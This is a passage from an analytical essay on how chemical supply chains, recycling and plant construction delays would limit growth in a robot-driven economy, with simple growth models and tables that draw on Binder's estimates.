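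To get those elements, the factory would process 40 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product, or 4,000 tonnes a year. Hydrofluoric acid would dissolve the soil so that the factory could separate its metals. The team also avoided catalysts made of rare metals:

- Sulfuric acid plants normally use vanadium pentoxide, and once used platinum. The lunar factory would use iron oxide, pumice or powdered ceramic instead.
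- Nitric acid plants use platinum. The lunar factory would pass nitrogen and oxygen through an electric spark, although this converts 2.5% of the gas at best.

The factory would recycle most of its process chemicals. For example, it would recover sulfur by roasting used calcium sulfate with carbon. Hydrogen was the tightest constraint. The soil would supply only about 200 kg a year, and the factory would need nearly two-thirds of that for water and ammonia. The supply would be just enough if spills and other losses stayed within 5%. Otherwise, the factory could import small amounts of hydrogen from Earth, which the team called a "vitamin". Simpler designs that extract only about six elements were expected to reach 60% to 90% closure, so they would have to import much more, including carbon, boron and chlorine in some form.

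The study is weak evidence that a short list is enough. It did not calculate how much of each element every machine would need, and its list contains no copper, photoresist, grease or adhesive. Even with so few materials, the chemical equipment would weigh 18 to 78 tonnes, a large share of a 100-tonne factory. Leaving out a rare element would avoid centuries of digging through lunar soil, but it would save much less time on Earth, where ores contain rare elements in far higher concentrations and the saving would be a mine and a refinery.

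### Designing out chemical inputs

Critics of self-copying factories object that machining metal parts is the easier part of the job. Plastics and lubricants alone need a lot of chemistry, and the epoxy in one motor depends on the long chain of plants described earlier. A steel furnace also needs heat-resistant bricks, a wire mill needs very hard dies, and acid pipes need protective coatings. Each of these requires further equipment and materials.

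Supporters reply that engineers can choose designs with simpler needs. One proposal is to move robot joints with pressurized oil. A single pump can drive many joints through small control valves, so the robot needs fewer large motors and magnets, less power electronics and no precision gears. In machine tools, a film of pressurized oil can support a moving part instead of hardened steel balls or rollers.

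Hydraulic joints replace several special products with a larger amount of an ordinary one, hydraulic oil. If each robot held 5 litres, ten million robots would need about 44,000 tonnes, seven times the weight of grease in the earlier estimate, but many plants can blend this oil. The robots would also need rubber seals, waste more energy and sometimes leak. Boston Dynamics built its Atlas humanoid with hydraulic joints for years but replaced it with an electric model in 2024, so today's buyers have not found the simpler chemistry a good enough reason to choose hydraulics.

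Smaller changes may be more practical. A metal sleeve can hold magnets on a rotor without glue, and aluminium wire can replace copper if the motor is larger. Designing chips with fewer layers of metal wiring can cut PFAS use in manufacturing by a factor of 1.7, according to *Modeling PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing to Quantify Trade-offs* (2025). Chipmakers cooled their equipment with water and glycol before they adopted fluorinated liquids, so factories making older kinds of chip might manage without them.

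The world economy already makes everything it uses, so a worldwide robot economy would not need any one factory to make all of its own inputs. It would gain most by redesigning products to avoid the few inputs that come from only one plant or one unfriendly country. Each redesign would need its own tests, so engineers would have to start before a shortage began.

### Recovering solvents, gases and metals

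Factories recover most solvents by distillation, which leaves dirt and dissolved solids behind. A plant that recovers 90% of its solvent after each use can use a litre ten times on average. Raising recovery to 95% increases that to twenty times, so the same supply of fresh solvent supports twice the output. Recycling works even in a fast-growing economy because the solvent comes back within days.

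Gas recovery can be just as quick. A factory collects the used gas, compresses it and removes impurities with filters or by cooling. Cooling works well for helium because almost everything else condenses or freezes first. But the factory needs airtight equipment, and the recovered gas has to pass the same purity tests as new gas.

Chipmakers already recover coolant from etching machines. Before servicing a machine, technicians drain the coolant and either reuse it or return it to the supplier for cleaning, according to the Semiconductor PFAS Consortium. Some older machines' tanks have no room for the coolant in the pipes, so more of it escapes.

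Recovery cannot supply the first fill of a new machine, though. If the number of machines doubles every year and they leak 10% of their coolant annually, then for every 100 tonnes in use, producers must supply coolant at a rate of 69 tonnes a year for new machines and 10 tonnes a year to replace leaks. Stopping every leak would reduce demand by only 13%, whereas it would eliminate demand if the number of machines were constant.

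Metals inside products take much longer to return. Recyclers can dissolve old magnets in acid and separate the rare earths with the same kinds of extractant that refiners use on ore. Magnets are about 30% rare earths, far richer than most ores, but recyclers have to wait until the robot wears out. As with precious metals in catalysts, today's scrap comes from a time when production was much smaller. If products last *L* years, output doubles every *D* years and recyclers recover a share *r* of the metal, scrap can supply

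share of current needs = *r* × 2^(−*L*/*D*)

The table assumes that recyclers recover 90%.

| Product life | Output grows 3% a year | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 64% |
| 1 year | 87% | 45% |
| 3 years | 82% | 11% |
| 5 years | 78% | 3% |
| 10 years | 67% | 0.1% |

Robots that wore out in six months would return much more metal, but factories would have to build many more of them. Scrap from the factory floor is a better source. Magnet makers commonly grind away about a quarter of the material when they shape magnets. If they recovered 90% of that waste within weeks, each tonne of new metal would yield almost 30% more magnets, enough to cover four to five months of growth.

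## How plant delays affect the growth of a whole economy

Stocks and substitutes can only cover shortages until new plants open, so growth still depends on how long plants take to build. In a simple model, an economy whose capital could otherwise double in about eight months takes two years to double if all its capital takes three years to build. If only the chemical plants take that long, and they make up 1% of the capital, the delay adds less than three weeks to the eight months, as long as the plants' owners order them far enough ahead.

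### The same delay for all capital

Imagine an economy with a single kind of capital, which makes more of itself. Each unit makes *a* units of new capital a year, and a new unit starts work *T* years after the economy commits resources to it. The capital that starts work today therefore comes from the output of *T* years ago:

*dK*/*dt* = *a* × *K*(*t* − *T*)

If capital grows steadily at a rate *g*, the amount *T* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−*gT*). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

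*g* = *a* e^(−*gT*)

Since *g* is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. If *a* and *T* are both 1, a guess of 0.5 for *g* makes the right side 0.61, and a guess of 0.6 makes it 0.55. The two sides are equal when *g* is 0.57.

| Delay | Growth rate if *a* = 1 | Doubling time if *a* = 1 | Doubling time if *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 8.3 months | 4.2 months |
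| 3 months | 0.82 | 10.2 months | 5.9 months |
| 1 year | 0.57 | 1.2 years | 9.8 months |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |

Better machines speed up growth less when delays are long. Without a delay, doubling *a* halves the doubling time, but with a three-year delay it cuts the doubling time by only about a quarter.

Estimates based on robots alone can therefore overstate growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) finds that the number of robots could double in a matter of months if factory construction were not the bottleneck. It adds that industry might eventually double as fast as fruit flies do, if robots could copy themselves that quickly. The robot in Forethought's estimate pays for itself in five months, which corresponds to an *a* of 2.4 and a doubling time of three and a half months. If robots and everything they needed took a year to build, the doubling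 time would be nine months.

But delays cannot bring growth down to today's pace. If *a* is 1, the average delay would have to be 14 years to slow growth to a doubling every five years, and 117 years to slow it to 3% a year. This supports the conclusion in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that construction delays cannot explain why most economists expect AI to add so little to growth.

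The delay in the formula is shorter than the time a plant takes to build. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait during construction is about half the construction time, as Binder points out. The full start-up time is then added, because all the materials have been committed by that point. Daqo's polysilicon plant in Baotou took 15 months to build and 3 to start up, so its average delay was about 10 or 11 months if spending was spread evenly over construction.

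### A delay in chemical plants alone

If only one kind of plant is slow to open, its owners can start earlier. An economy growing at 0.7 a year becomes about four times as large in two years (e^(0.7 × 2) ≈ 4). The owner of a plant that will open in two years must therefore order about four times the capacity that today's customers need. The next table gives this multiple for other cases.

| Time until the plant opens | Economy doubles every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
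|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 years | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

Ordering early ties up resources that could have built something else. To see how much this slows growth, suppose that slow plants account for a share *s* of the capital the economy would need if nothing took time to build. They have a delay of *T*, and all other capital has a delay of *t*. The growth rate then satisfies

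*g* × [(1 − *s*) e^(*gt*) + *s* e^(*gT*)] = *a*

With *a* at 1 and *t* at three months, the doubling times in months are:

| Slow plants' share of capital | Delay of 1 year | Delay of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| 1% | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 23.8 |

If no plants were slow, the doubling time would be 10.2 months. A slow sector therefore does little harm while it is small.

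Delays slow growth more in a faster economy. If *a* were 2, the economy would double every 5.9 months without slow plants. Putting 1% of its capital in plants with a three-year delay would raise the doubling time to 7.0 months, while a one-year delay would raise it to only 6.0 months. Shortening chemical projects from three years to one therefore matters most if the faster estimates of doubling time, four to eight months, are right.

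All of this assumes that owners know what to order. Suppose they expect demand for an additive to double every two years, and it actually doubles every year. When a plant ordered today opens in two years, capacity will have doubled but demand will have quadrupled. Owners have to choose the size of the order at the start, so they need to forecast demand over the full two years, not just over the average delay.

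If nobody foresees the need for a product, and there is no stock or substitute, everything that depends on it must wait until a new plant is built. Growth can then return to its old rate, because the owner can make the plant as large as necessary, but the economy never makes up the lost time. If an economy that normally doubled every year halted for six months in every three years, it would double two and a half times in those three years instead of three. Its average doubling time would rise from 12 months to 14.4.

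### Binder's delays for process industries

Binder's first calculation uses only two delays, one for buildings and other structures and one for everything else. Structures make up about half of the capital, so their delay strongly affects the result. The table assumes that equipment takes about five weeks to reach its user and start work. It includes the cost of robots and computing, but not the extra cost of poorer ores and cleaner energy.

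| Delay for structures | Growth rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 11.1 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 11.9 |
| 6 months | 0.66 | 12.6 |
| 1 year | 0.59 | 14.1 |
| 2 years | 0.48 | 17.3 |

With no delays, the economy grows at a rate of 0.79 per year and doubles every 10.5 months. In the worst case Binder calculates, where structures take two years and equipment takes six months, it still doubles every 18 months.

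This version treats a chemical plant's building like an electronics factory's, so it leaves out the long start-up of process plants. Binder later gave each industry its own delays and added a separate commissioning delay for nineteen of them, mostly heavy process industries such as chemicals, refining, metals, cement and chipmaking.

Binder assumes that AI would cut commissioning time to about a third of what it is now, that permits would take no time, and that construction would match the fastest projects so far. Some steps have a physical minimum time, including conditioning new catalyst, hardening concrete and curing furnace linings.

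Binder also leaves out order backlogs. A large transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one because the makers have so many orders. The model includes only the three months. That is reasonable for steady growth, since transformer factories would expand along with their customers, but it is too optimistic for the first few years.

These delays lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 a year and lengthen the doubling time from 10.5 to 12.2 months. By the formula for a single kind of capital, an average delay of 2.6 months on everything would have the same effect. The next table shows how the rate rises again when Binder changes production methods.

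| Calculation, with delays shortened by AI | Growth rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12.2 |
| Without offices and other things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 5.9–6.5 |
| With older methods for many products, better management and cheaper equipment, and without offices | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–4.9 |

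Assuming a threefold cut in start-up time is probably too optimistic for a continuous chemical plant. Daqo needed three months with human workers, so a threefold cut would leave one month, but drying, heating and settling alone would take two to five months by the earlier estimate. This error has little effect on total growth, however. In the example above, raising the delay from three months to a year for 1% of capital added only a few days to the doubling time.

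One of Binder's checks shows that a small industry can matter more than this. The model assumes that sawmills use trees that are already standing, so finished wood is ready 90 days after harvest. If production took a full year instead, the growth rates that Binder gets with older methods would fall by 0.15 to 0.45. Forestry is small, but wood goes into many other products, and the wait applies to every batch of it, not just to new equipment. At a growth rate of 1.7, resources committed a year before delivery could have grown 5.5-fold in that time if used elsewhere in the economy. The model does not include replacing wood with other materials, which builders would surely try to do.

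Few chemicals tie up their ingredients for that long, since a batch usually takes days or weeks at most. Materials that need months of ageing tests before each batch can leave the factory, if there are any, would come closer.

Energy could slow the economy more than chemicals could. In the first part of the series, a grid of solar panels with four hours of battery storage reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, even at the costs expected for 2030, and nuclear power reduces it to 0.50. More recently, Binder wrote that an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. Slower growth would make chemical plants easier to plan. If the economy grows at 0.45 a year, the owner of a plant that opens in two years has to order 2.5 times today's capacity, compared with four times at 0.7.

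### Products that disappear in an average

Binder notes that such a model would ideally have one sector for each product and measure output in tonnes or units. That is unworkable with millions of products, so the tables use 398 sectors and measure output in dollars.

Suppose a chemical sector sells $100 billion of products a year, including $1 million of a gear-grease additive from a single plant. If output of everything else doubles and output of the additive stays the same, the sector's total is 0.0005% below the $200 billion target. In the model, chemicals have kept pace, but robot makers have only half the additive they need, and more of any other chemical will not help them.

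The capital figures are even coarser. The US government publishes them for about 70 industries, and the model gives each of the 398 sectors the figure for its industry. All chemicals are in one industry, so the model assigns a photoresist maker the same amount of capital per dollar of sales as a fertilizer maker.

Averaging delays also understates the capital that owners must commit, because that capital rises more than proportionally with the delay. In a hypothetical sector, 90% of the capital has a delay of six months and 10% has a delay of three years, so the average is nine months. At a growth rate of 0.7 per year, a nine-month delay multiplies the capital that owners must commit by 1.7, but calculating the two groups separately gives the correct multiple of 2.1. The slowest 10% accounts for almost 40% of the capital committed.

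Binder compared tables with different amounts of detail. Without delays, the growth rate is 0.71 with 71 sectors and 0.79 with 398. A 45-sector version built from international data gives 0.54 for the United States, against 0.61 with free labour. This second comparison is less exact because the data on capital also differ. Finer tables raise the growth rate because the economy can expand the parts of an industry that need little capital and shrink those that need a lot.

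This is good evidence that coarse tables do not exaggerate growth by averaging capital needs. But even in the finest tables, one sector can include thousands of chemicals, so we can't use this evidence to draw conclusions about single plants.

The objection has two good replies. The first is that in steady growth, output of every product grows at the same rate, so the mix within each sector stays the same. Doubling the output of an additive made at one plant means building a second plant, which is no harder in principle than building a hundred more plants for a chemical that already has a hundred.

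The other is that the low value of these products makes excess capacity cheap. Suppose that specialty chemicals take 1% of capital and that their makers build three times the capacity they expect to need for every product, because nobody can predict which ones will run short. In the earlier example, this would lengthen the doubling time from 10.3 to 10.6 months with a one-year delay, and from 10.8 to a still tolerable 11.9 months with a three-year delay.

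Binder, commenting as djbinder, made a similar argument about chips, as described earlier. The reader who had raised the problem was not convinced, and thought the answer depended on whether much higher spending could speed up the expansion of a very complex sector with long lead times. That reader suggested that the bottleneck might appear only after the fourth doubling. Another reader thought it might be hard to expand production of the most advanced chips quickly, but much easier for chips with larger features.

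*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by someone who works in the industry, estimates that AI could plan and design a factory ten times faster and do the engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster. Factories are also short of technicians who can repair the machines, but robots would do that job in a robot economy. Equipment and materials would still take time. If engineering takes up 40% of the time an expansion takes, doing it 1,000 times faster shortens the project by just under 40%.

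The objection is strongest for newcomers without a proven process and for by-products such as iridium, because extra spending does little for either. It is weak for the many chemicals whose makers could order copies of their own plants a year ahead.

### The first few doublings

The growth rates so far apply to an economy that already has the right mix of factories. Today's economy has too few machine shops and steel mills, and too many stores and offices. Binder therefore distinguishes between growth that starts from today's economy and growth in one that already has the right mix.

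Starting from today's economy, electricity output would double in about four years and double again in another two, according to Binder. The next table shows how much of this time is due to delays. It assumes that half of all output goes into investment, as long as people's consumption does not fall, and that all capital has the same delay.

| Delay for all capital | First doubling of electricity (years) | Second doubling (years) |
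|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 6 months | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 5.8 | 2.6 |

A one-year delay adds more than three years to the first doubling but only about eight months to the second. The first takes so long because the economy has to build in several rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before. It needs more machine tools before it can build enough equipment factories, and those factories have to open before it can build many power stations.

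This slow start helps most chemical producers. If they order a copy of an existing plant as soon as the boom begins, and it takes 12 to 18 months to complete, it will open long before electricity output has doubled. Many could also run their current plants harder in the meantime.

Producers of materials for machinery and metals have much less time. In Binder's model, machinery's share of output rises about 16-fold, from 1.1% today to 17.1% in the fastest-growing economy, and the share of primary metals rises 11-fold. Prices would change, so these shares are only a rough guide. With a six-month delay, electricity output would be four times today's level after 6.6 years. If the rest of the economy had also grown fourfold and machinery had reached its new share, output of an additive used only in machinery would need to have grown 64-fold. It would have had to double every 13 months on average,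 compared with every 22 months for Chinese polysilicon output between 2020 and 2024.

Machinery output would grow faster than this average early on, because it first doubles within months. If machinery output doubled every six months, an additive plant that took a year to build would open when demand was four times its starting level. To cover the gap until then, users would need a stock equal to 14 months of use at the starting rate, compared with about five months if demand doubled once a year.

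The model also assumes a planner who knows from the start what every industry will need and chooses the best path. Real producers would lack this knowledge. To keep the calculation manageable, the model uses 71 sectors, one of which contains all chemicals, so the planner never has to decide which additive to expand. A reader who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's analyses show such growth is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. For chemicals, that likelihood depends largely on orders, because somebody has to pay for thousands of small plants in the first year or so, when electricity output has barely grown and most of the robots that will need their products do not exist yet.
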